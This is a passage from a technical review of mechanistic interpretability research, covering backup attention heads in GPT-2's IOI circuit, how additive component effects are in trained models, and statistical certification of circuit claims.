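Before taking E, the change in u's effect on the logits is exactly the sum of all the Möbius terms that contain u and at least one member of P, counted as damage. With three name movers, each head has seven such terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. The method measures only their sum, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel. Scoring the 141 candidates takes 283 runs per prompt, in addition to the clean run.

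The researchers tested whether the score could recover the eight known backups. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method, intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Sum of pairwise interactions only | 0.927 |
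| How strongly a head is active together with the name movers, intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 shows how little ordinary attribution reveals about these backups. But ablation is less necessary than this gap suggests, because checking which heads are active together with the name movers reaches 0.93 in the intact model. This doesn't contradict the proof, since the check compares heads with one another. The small difference between 0.927 and 0.941 suggests that pairwise interactions provide most of the useful information.

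The ranking isn't precise enough to serve as a list of backups. Four of the eight known backups are in its top eight, and six are in its top twenty.

To test whether the selected heads compensate, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held other heads at their original outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal. Holding the known backups fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the method's top eight heads fixed lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. But holding the eight heads most active together with the name movers lowered it by 1.97, so the test can show that a set of heads matters without showing that it is the right one.

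Another test removed each selected set along with the name movers and compared the result with removing the known backups. Conditional co-ablation came closest, though its advantage over random heads was modest. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average for conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random heads and 1.79 for heads active together with the name movers.

### Eight other models

No other model has a documented set of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models from six families, with up to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used each method to choose ten more heads. They then removed all 14 and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens.

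Removing the heads found by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing random heads in the eight models tested. The average over model families was 6.7, slightly below the 6.9 for AtP\*, which uses only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation's heads did more damage than AtP\*'s in five of the eight models.

This test may favour methods that look for generally important heads, since removing any head involved in copying does damage, whether or not it was dormant before. If Rushing and Nanda are right that induction heads are rarely repaired, there may also have been few backups to find. The result shows that the method selects relevant heads in other models, but not that backups are common there.

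In a further test on GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues compared the scores with each head's measured share of the repair. They did this for four kinds of primary heads, with three prompt templates each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

### What noising and denoising each miss

Unlike conditional co-ablation, comparing noising with denoising doesn't require a starting list of primary heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues made this comparison on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Their results for single heads show that noising and denoising each miss a different part of the circuit.

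The clearest example is the name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero). Its effect is 2.58 when measured by denoising, the highest of all 144 heads, but only 0.29 by noising, which ranks 12th. Restoring L9H9 in the corrupted run makes a large difference because no other head there supplies the name "Mary", while in the clean run other heads can compensate for its loss.

The four backups that most resemble name movers follow the same pattern, ranking between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

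The nine heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine rank between 2nd and 26th under noising, but only one ranks in the top 26 under denoising. Restoring one of these heads in the corrupted run has almost no effect, because the heads that would use its signal still receive corrupted information from elsewhere.

The effects of larger groups are harder still to predict from single heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the circuit, the rest of the heads, or both with activations from the corrupted prompt:

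| Heads replaced | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

In 860 of the 1,000 pairs, replacing every head does less damage than replacing only the circuit. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, so replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been replaced, they push towards the wrong name, and replacing them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.1.

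The joint effect is about 2.5 smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, whereas for the name movers and their backups it was larger than the sum. So no single correction factor could convert the effects of single heads into the effects of groups, even within one model on one task.

### Which heads interact

A low score for noising and a high one for denoising suggest that a head is redundant, but they don't identify what it is redundant with. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the four backups that resemble name movers are redundant with the name movers by measuring each backup's effect with and without the name movers in place. For three of the four, L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10, the effect changed by at most 0.02.

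Some of the less typical backups responded more strongly. L10H2, which copies both names, had an effect of 0.05 with the name movers in place and 0.31 without them. L11H2, which favors the wrong name, went from −0.36 to +0.24, so it changed from hurting performance on the task to improving it.

This seems to conflict with the finding that the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled. One possible explanation is that the direct contribution measures what a head writes, while the noising effect also includes the response of later heads. If one backup is missing, the others may compensate, so testing the backups one at a time could have the same problem as testing the name movers one at a time. The two experiments also used different replacement values. Researchers could settle the question by removing the name movers and then removing the backups in groups.

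The circuit also contains synergy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of one S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect the repetition. In every pair, each head mattered less once the other was removed. We would expect this if one head supplies information that the other passes on. Most of these heads score close to zero by denoising, so a search that kept only heads with high denoising scores would discard both members of many pairs before testing them together.

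The negative name movers also depend on the S-inhibition heads. Removing one of these, L8H6, cuts the harm that each negative name mover does to the task by about half.

Aghilar and colleagues tested every subset of ten heads from the circuit and also found redundant backups and synergistic pairs. The name mover L9H6 had a negative uniqueness score, meaning that adding it to the least favourable set of other heads made the predictions worse. A head that improves predictions in the intact model can therefore worsen them in another context, and an average over contexts can hide this.

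### Does ablation create the backups?

Ablation may create combinations of activations that no input would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that these could cause apparent repair by accident. The effect of normalisation turned out to be a by-product of simple arithmetic rather than the purposeful repair they had first assumed. They suspect that other cases may have similar explanations.

Several of Gong and colleagues' controls count against this for the IOI backups. Their main experiment used zeros, the replacement most likely to disturb normalisation. Conditional co-ablation recovered the backups slightly better with averages, resampled activations or random values of a similar size, scoring 0.96 to 0.97. When they kept the normalisation scales at their original values, the score rose to 0.983 and the backups retained about 80% of their growth, so normalisation had mostly added noise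 from other heads.

The response is specific to the name movers, so general damage doesn't explain the result either. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average score of 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

The backups' response also grows gradually. As the researchers turned down the name movers' outputs in steps of 25%, the size of the backups' outputs rose by about 4% per step, while random heads hardly changed. If the response were an artifact of pushing the network into extreme states, it would more likely appear only near full removal.

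Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by ablation, so testing an ablation method against them also risks circularity. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five heads they found were known backups. Conditional co-ablation recovered the list with a score of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

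These controls apply to one circuit in a small model and don't show that the backups ever replace the name movers in normal use. But Rushing and Nanda report that, on more general text, the backup heads sometimes copy names even in the intact model.

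## How close to additive are trained models in practice?

The name movers and their backups were far from additive, but random sets of 11 heads in the same model were roughly additive. Results from other studies are similarly mixed. In some, one number per component predicts the effect of removing many components at once, while in others the prediction is poor. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which parts the studies remove, how many they remove and how they measure the output.

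### Sixteen features at one layer

The most direct measurement comes from Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activation as a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. The sum is additive by design, but the layers that read it may not respond additively. To test this, the researchers take four steps for each prompt:

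1. Choose the 16 most active features at one layer and one token position.
2. Draw 384 random subsets, keeping each feature with probability 1/2. Subtract the contributions of the dropped features and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.
3. Run the remaining layers and record one score, usually a logit difference.
4. Fit a constant and one number per feature to 256 of the subsets, then predict the scores of the other 128.

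The SAE additivity residual is the share of variance that single effects leave unexplained:

residual = mean squared error of the best additive fit / variance of the score across subsets.

The residual is 0 for an additive function and can reach 1, as for two-bit parity. For a pure AND or OR gate it is only 1/3. For AND, the best additive fit predicts −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, where the true outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Every prediction is off by 1/4, so the mean squared error is 1/16, which is a third of the outputs' variance of 3/16. A low residual is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it may seem, since single effects can explain two thirds of the variance even when the output is purely an interaction.

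Ma and colleagues tested six tasks in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Median residuals ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single effects explained 92% to 98% of the variance, well above the two thirds they explain for a gate.

To test whether the additivity depends on the SAE features themselves, the researchers replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that span the same directions and have the same total. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the residual was 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the mixtures. The features had the lower residual in all 18 combinations of model and task, but the difference was sometimes tiny, as in Mistral-7B's greater-than task (0.065 against 0.066). The median residual for the mixtures never exceeded 0.18. Most of the additivity therefore doesn't depend on the SAE having found the right features. The later layers respond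 almost linearly to changes of this kind, however the changes are divided.

Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of features raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.978 to 0.996. The improvement matters more for some questions, such as whether a subset would score above or below the intact model. Ma and colleagues found that the additive fit got this wrong about 9% of the time and the pairwise fit about 5%.

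In the main tests, all 16 features are at the same layer and position, so none can feed into another, and the layers are fairly late. At the earliest layers tested, residuals for copying, factual recall and IOI were between 0.11 and 0.28. They fell towards the last layer in eight of nine comparisons. Residuals for the random mixtures also fell in eight of nine, which suggests that part of the decline comes from having less computation left after later layers. The residual can also grow with the number of features. In Gemma-3 1B, the residual for greater-than rose from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with twenty.

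### Sixteen steering directions

The same researchers found much less additivity when they combined steering directions, which people add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They took 16 published directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations. They scored each combination by the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

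| Fit | Residual | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.389 | 0.779 |

Single effects explained only about a third of the variance, so someone who tested each direction alone and combined the best ones could easily choose a poor combination.

This experiment adds directions instead of removing features, spreads them over 16 layers, and counts right answers instead of measuring logits. Any of these differences from the first experiment could raise the residual. A direction added at layer 12 changes what later layers compute before the next direction is added, and a right-or-wrong score doesn't reflect changes too small to alter the chosen option. Scoring the same 1,024 combinations by the logit of the correct answer would separate the effect of the scoring method from the effects of the other two differences.

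The exact figures are also uncertain. With 384 combinations instead of 1,024, the residual for 16 directions was 0.78. Results for single subjects, with 100 questions each, ranged from 0.22 for engineering to 0.92 for chemistry. In four of the 14 subjects, the pairwise fit ranked combinations worse than the additive one did, though sometimes only slightly. The pairwise fit has 137 coefficients, so it can easily overfit such coarse scores.

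### One number per component, fitted to many removals

Additive fits can also cover a whole network. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) removed random sets of components from image classifiers tens of thousands of times, then used linear regression to give each component a score for each image. In a network with 22,720 convolutional filters (small pattern detectors), they set 5% of the filters to zero at a time. The sum of the scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the true output on new random sets.

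They also tried the obvious alternative of removing each filter alone and adding up the effects, but this prediction correlated at only 0.34. Both predictions are sums with one number per filter, so the improvement comes entirely from choosing better numbers. When a network isn't additive, the effects of removing parts one at a time don't give the best additive summary of it.

Fitted scores can be useful even when they miss a lot. Shah and colleagues used them to select eight filters whose removal cut accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy.

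Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the method to ten models that answer questions about images. 10,000 times per image, they blocked the flow of image information through a random 75% of the attention heads by replacing the image content each head reads with an average. An additive fit explained at least 77% of the variance on average in every model. Ablating heads one at a time, however, had little effect. In 80% of cases in one 7-billion-parameter model, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit.

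The table compares these results. For the image classifiers, the share of variance is roughly the square of the reported correlation.

| Study | Parts | Share removed | Output | Variance explained by an additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, removal | 16 SAE features, one layer | 50% | Logits | 92–98% |
| Kim and colleagues | All attention heads | 75% | Logit | 77% or more |
| Shah and colleagues, small images | 2,306 filters | 10% | Logit margin | About 55% |
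| Shah and colleagues, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | Logit margin | About 42% |
| Ma and colleagues, steering | 16 directions, 16 layers | 50% left out | Accuracy | About 36% |

It may seem odd that removing three quarters of the heads gives a better fit than removing a twentieth of the filters. One reason may be estimation error, since the ImageNet fit has 22,720 scores to learn from 100,000 removals. Another is that the share removed changes how visible an interaction is. For the two-part gates, the residual of the best additive fit is:

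| Share of parts kept | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3/4 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

When most parts are missing, two redundant parts are rarely present together, so whichever one remains usually matters, and the OR gate looks nearly additive. Kim and colleagues therefore tested the heads under conditions that hide redundancy. Their other results show that the heads were redundant. They had to restore far fewer heads to recover 80% of the normal logit than they had to remove to bring it below 20%, and this gap grew with model size. An additive fit can therefore describe a heavily damaged model well even if the intact model is highly redundant.

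### Removing chosen parts together

A simpler test is to remove a few chosen parts together and divide the damage by the sum of the damages from removing each part alone. Backups give a ratio above 1, such as the 1.9 for the name movers and their backups. An AND gate with two inputs gives 1/2, because removing either input does all the damage. Many papers, however, call a ratio below 1 redundancy because the effects overlap. Since papers use such labels differently, only the ratios can be compared across papers, and only if their units are comparable.

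The largest of these studies concerns Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed SAE features at one layer, individually and together, and measured the effect on features at a later layer. For pairs from the same biological pathway, the median ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects was 0.74. For eight groups of three, the ratio averaged 0.59. Of 5,000 measured joint effects on later features, 94% were smaller than the sum of the single effects and 0.14% were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy is a fundamental design principle of the model.

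By the definitions above, ratios like these would point to parts that depend on one another, not to backups. But the unit of measurement could also produce them without any interaction. In tracing the circuit, Kendiukhov measures effects with Cohen's d, an average change divided by a measure of spread. Suppose the joint removals use the same unit, with the spread taken across cells, and two features cause independent changes with the same average and spread. Removing both then doubles the average change but multiplies the spread by only √2. The ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71, although the changes add up exactly. For three features it is 1/√3, or 0.58.

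These values are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. One triplet that mixed two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, as low as the rest. That also fits this explanation better than the idea that features in a pathway duplicate one another, though it is only one triplet. Repeating the analysis with unstandardised changes would show which explanation is correct.

Units also complicate a study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, told Gemma-2-9B to play three kinds of agreeable character and removed attention heads that seemed to matter for each. They measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the removal. For pairs of heads, the ratio ranged from 0.16 to 1.74. For the top six heads together, it was 0.17 to 0.24, depending on the character, and for the top ten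 it was 0.96 to 1.48.

For small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If two heads each push the logits equally far in the same direction, removing both doubles the change and quadruples the divergence, which is then twice the sum of the divergences from removing each head alone, a ratio of 2. If they push in opposite directions, the changes cancel and the ratio is 0. Every pair ratio that Jain and colleagues report lies between these limits, so all of them could come from heads whose effects on the logits simply add. For ten heads, the upper limit is 10. The ratios show that some heads push the logits in the same direction and others in opposite directions, but they don't show that the heads interact.

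*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides clearer evidence because it uses logit differences. It tests all 15 pairs of the six most important heads in a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments. Pairs from different layers were roughly additive. Removing two similar first-layer heads one at a time lowered the logit difference by a total of 2.24, but removing both together lowered it by only 0.73. Removing at least one of them alone must therefore lower it by 1.12 or more, which exceeds the effect of removing both. Neither an AND gate nor a backup behaves like this. One head probably causes errors in later layers when its partner is missing, and replacing the removed heads' outputs with zeros may contribute.

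Two further studies report joint effects smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) finds a joint effect 24% below the sum when it removes both heads and MLP neurons from the medical model AlphaMed-8B. The other models it tests show small differences, and nobody has replicated any of the measurements. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removes five induction heads and the larger group of heads they belong to. In four models, the damage from removing the five and the damage from removing the rest add up to well over the damage from removing the whole group. In Pythia-2.8B, however, removing the whole group destroys 97% of the ability being measured, so the score has too little room left to show a second large loss in full.

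### Building pairs into the features

If features interact, a method for finding features could include the interactions from the start. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, change the SAE's reconstruction of an activation from a weighted sum of features to

constant + single-feature terms + pair terms + triple terms.

Their standard example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE must represent it either with its own feature or as "star" plus "coffee", and the second option can't distinguish the company from a text that mentions both. A pair term can add a direction that appears only when both features are active. All pairs share a small set of interaction directions to limit the number of parameters, which adds about 3% to the size of the SAE for GPT-2 small.

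The researchers trained ordinary and polynomial versions of three kinds of SAE on four language models. When they used a single feature to classify texts, the polynomial versions scored about 8 percentage points higher on average. The strength of a pair term was almost unrelated to how often its two features occurred together (correlation 0.06), so the terms don't just reflect common word pairs. A language model rated 12% of 70,000 pair terms as matching the combined meaning of their two features very well.

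But these results are weak evidence that the models' own activations contain such products. If they did, adding pair terms should reduce the reconstruction error, but it fell in only three of the 12 comparisons and rose in seven, mostly by small amounts. The extra terms seem to help mainly by changing which single features the SAE learns. The steering test doesn't isolate the interactions either, because Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 small by adding the two single-feature directions without the pair term. This moved the target word up the model's ranking more than ordinary SAE directions did for 21 of 27 concepts, so the single directions had improved.

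Even a perfect polynomial SAE would describe only how features combine within an activation. Ma and colleagues instead measure how features combine to affect the model's behaviour. Across six SAEs for the same layer, they found that reconstruction quality hardly predicted the additive fit's errors.

### What separates the cases

Smaller interventions are usually more additive, as the curvature bound for patching predicts. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each dropped feature's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. Shah and colleagues fitted scores to removals of 10% of the filters in their smaller network. When they tested those scores on removals of 15%, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68. Size isn't the only factor, since the name movers and their backups interact far more than random sets of the same number of heads.

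These studies replace activations with zeros or averages and use no second prompt, so the differences described here don't come from the distance between prompts, which matters in patching.

How the chosen parts relate to one another explains more of the departure from additivity. Aghilar and colleagues scored all 45 pairs among ten heads of the IOI circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads, which both signal that a name has occurred twice, had an average redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. Induction and S-inhibition heads, which act one after the other, had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy. A researcher who selects the most important heads for a task will tend to include both kinds of pair. Randomly chosen parts mostly do unrelated things, so their combined effects are closer to additive. Averages over random subsets therefore understate the interactions within a circuit.

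The unit used to measure a model's output strongly affects the size of an interaction, and sometimes creates one. Accuracy, KL divergence and standardised effect sizes can all make additive changes look non-additive, as probability did for the two weight pieces that produce a closing bracket. The studies with the best additive fits all measured logits. But the name movers and the particle classifier show large interactions even in logits, so choosing a better unit removes only some interactions.

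These results suggest that single effects predict joint effects well when the parts are in the same late layer and do different jobs, and effects are measured in logits, but poorly when the parts replace one another or act in sequence. This conclusion rests partly on comparing experiments that differ in several respects, because no study has varied all of these conditions separately.

### From small models to large ones

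The language and vision-language models in these studies have at most 13 billion parameters, and most are much smaller. Most of the tasks have one-word answers. The available comparisons across model sizes show no consistent trend. Kim and colleagues found more redundancy in larger models. In Koromilas and colleagues' classification test, the advantage of pair terms shrank from about 12 points in GPT-2 small to about 3 in Gemma-2 2B, the largest model they tried.

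Ma and colleagues measured residuals for copying a repeated name in seven models. At the latest layer tested, the residual was 0.001 in Pythia-70M, 0.013 in GPT-2 small, 0.012 in Gemma-3 4B, 0.020 in Mistral-7B and 0.256 in Llama-3.1 8B. The differences may not be due to size, because the models also differ in their SAEs and in how many layers remain after the measured one. Mistral-7B is nearly as large as Llama but has a much smaller residual.

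Interactions can also change as a model of fixed size trains. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows two attention heads that help a small Pythia model interpret ambiguous words. Early in training, removing both heads did much more damage than removing either one. By the end, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both, so a measurement from one checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

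## What can a finite set of interventions establish about a circuit?

An additive fit predicts how much removing some of a model's components changes its output. Researchers who report a circuit usually make a more definite claim, such as that certain heads are enough for a task or that no smaller group would be enough. When effects aren't additive, these claims differ greatly in how many sets of components they cover.

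Suppose a researcher proposes that three of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form a circuit, and counts a set of heads as sufficient if it produces the behaviour in more than a chosen share of trials.

| Claim | Sets of heads it covers |
|---|---|
| These three heads suffice | 1 |
| Removing these three together destroys the behaviour | 1 |
| Some set of at most three heads suffices | 497,784, of which one must succeed |
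| No smaller set suffices | 10,440, which must all fail |
| No other set of three suffices | 487,343, which must all fail |
| Every set that suffices includes this head | about 10^43 sets without the head, which must all fail |

"These parts are needed" can mean either the second claim or the last. In the OR game, removing A and B together destroys the output, but neither belongs to every sufficient set, because each suffices alone. The counts also grow quickly with the size of the circuit. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, and GPT-2 small has about 8 × 10^27 sets with fewer heads than that.

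If effects were additive, 144 measurements would settle every row, because the best set of three would be the three heads with the largest effects. Under the weaker assumption that adding a head never makes the output worse, a researcher could test the last claim by removing only the head in question from the intact model. But some heads, such as the negative name movers, do make the output worse.

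### How many trials a claim needs

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out which claims a finite experiment can settle and how many trials it takes. It calls a claim certified if the claim passes a test that a false claim would pass with probability at most α, usually 5%, whatever the true mechanism and however long the experiment runs.

The cost depends on the mechanisms that would make the claim false. For any way of dividing the trials among possible interventions, one of these rivals is the hardest to distinguish from the actual mechanism. The information distance D\* is the average evidence per trial against that rival, measured as a KL divergence, under the best division of trials. A test that is sure to certify a true claim then needs, on average, at least

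ln(1/α) / D\* trials.

If D\* is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues describe two small networks, one recurrent and one a simple chain, that produce the same outputs with the same probabilities after two steps. Testing inputs and outputs at that delay can never tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. A perfectly dormant backup poses the same problem if researchers only ablate single heads in the intact model.

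To test circuits in language models, He and colleagues apply activation patching to pairs of prompts with different correct answers. They patch a set of heads, at the last token only, from a source prompt into the other prompt. The trial succeeds if the model then prefers the source prompt's answer. Patching every head at that token gives the same result as running the source prompt normally, so it succeeds whenever the model answers the source prompt correctly. A claim that a set of heads is sufficient is therefore informative only if the set is small.

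For the claim that some set of at most k components suffices, D\* depends only on the best set. If that set succeeds at a rate μ and the threshold is τ, then

D\* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)).

With μ = 0.94 and τ = 0.90, D\* is 0.01023. Since ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, the minimum is 2.996 / 0.01023, or about 293 trials. The table compares this minimum with the median number of trials in simulated tests to find the best of 42 candidate sets in a small recurrent network.

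| Success rate of the best set | Minimum trials | Median trials used |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 90.5% | 21,200 | 83,700 |

Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the cost.

To certify that no smaller set suffices, researchers have to test every smaller set, but most fail quickly. A set that succeeds 90% of the time would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to dismiss a set. Testing more sets doesn't raise the chance of a false certification, because that requires dismissing a set that does suffice, and the chance of dismissing it doesn't depend on how many other sets are tested. The total number of trials still grows with the number of sets, since each set needs its own.

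A simpler and common procedure is to score every candidate on one batch of prompts and report the best. The best of many noisy scores is likely to be too high. In GPT-2 models, this procedure produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certification test made no such error in 3,600 runs.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

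He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. All 30 networks were always right. At a threshold of 90%, the smallest sufficient set had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 networks and four units in 1 network.

They also compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate on the IOI task.

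| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

The five seed models differ in the number of heads they need only at the stricter 95% threshold, where a pair with a 95.6% success rate passes and one with 90.7% doesn't. In the model with seed 21, the number of heads needed at this threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while the best pair's success rate stayed between 93.7% and 96.3%. Counting heads can therefore exaggerate small differences near a threshold. GPT-2 small differs more substantially from the other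 models, since its best pair succeeds less than half the time.

The three heads in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads. None succeeds alone in more than about 7% of trials, but together they succeed in 90.5%. Strong synergy would produce this gap, but so would right-or-wrong scoring if each head moved the logits part of the way. These circuits are much smaller than the 26-head IOI circuit, partly because they exclude heads that act at earlier words.

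### Which claims were certified

The largest experiment covers seven instruction-tuned models, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks each: IOI, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, He and colleagues searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. They then registered their claims, with a predicted number of trials for each, before starting the test.

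The researchers tested 223 claims of the form "some set of at most k heads suffices". They certified 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of trials fell within the predicted range. The success rate was high partly because the researchers registered only claims that looked true in the pilot.

All three failures involved a 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the leading sets succeeded in 98.04% to 98.10% of trials. At a true rate of 98.04%, the formula requires about 730,000 trials, but the budget was 200,000.

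He and colleagues also tested 118 claims that no single head, or no pair of heads, suffices, and certified all of them. At a threshold of 90%, ruling out all single heads took about 700 to 2,600 trials per model and task. Ruling out all pairs took 110,000 to 330,000, and the researchers attempted this only in models with fewer than 200,000 pairs.

In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together determined the exact size of the smallest sufficient set at a 90% threshold. For capital cities, for example, that size was three heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, two in the 1.5-billion model and three in the 3-billion model. For IOI in the largest model, the results show only that the smallest set has between two and seven heads. Excluding sets of three would be much harder, because even a model with 336 heads has 6.3 million such sets, which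 would require more than 12 million trials at two per set.

The same approach certified claims about an internal mechanism by which five of the models refuse harmful requests. None of the certified claims covers whether another set of the same size would also suffice, or what the heads compute. He and colleagues did check uniqueness in the five GPT-2 models that differ only in their seed, by measuring all 10,296 pairs of heads on a fixed collection of 2,048 prompt pairs. In each model, exactly one pair of heads succeeded more than 90% of the time. The certified guarantees apply to the average over prompts from the same templates, so a sufficient set may fail on up to 10% of those prompts, and may fail more often on other prompts.

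### Several circuits for one behaviour

In small networks, researchers can check whether a circuit is unique by listing every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR (two-bit parity). With the rest of the network deleted, 85 circuits still gave the right answer on every test input. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

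When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of this kind rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the OR game to show that more than one circuit can reproduce the same output. A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is A OR B, so either one alone is enough to reproduce it. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the circuit containing both, but it gives no reason to choose A over B, because they play the same role in the model.

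More varied interventions settle the question. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The opposite intervention rules out the circuit containing only A, so the pair is the only correct explanation left. Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

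Several circuits can also explain the same behaviour when interactions are weak. Suppose four parts each add 1 to a score and the pass mark is 2. Any of the six pairs is enough to pass, even though the parts' effects on the score are additive. Additivity would make a good circuit easy to find, but not necessarily unique.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports a similar result in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions that take two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as "France", above the final one.

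Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that the whole group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. Yavuz identified these subsets by comparing logits and didn't check them by generating text. Yet only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons departed from additivity by more than the measurement threshold, and a scaled sum of the neurons' individual effects typically explained 84–90% of the variance.

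Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that whether neurons are "needed" can depend on the replacement value. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with values from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, because these 12 neurons hardly vary from question to question. The model relies on their constant output, but the experiment gives no evidence that they carry information about a particular country.

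Two different circuits may also describe the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. They varied how common the copied tokens were in the training data and ran each extraction three times. The circuits' edges differed, even between runs with tokens from the same frequency range. But edges found for one frequency range also helped with tokens from the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

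Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time. In a control experiment with two rules that did use different components, their tests detected the difference. They also found that a claim of sufficiency depends heavily on what a circuit includes. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept all the outgoing connections of the selected components instead of only the selected edges.

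However, different circuits aren't always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and finds that the resulting circuits differ in function. Researchers therefore have to test each circuit under the other conditions before deciding whether two circuits represent one mechanism or two.

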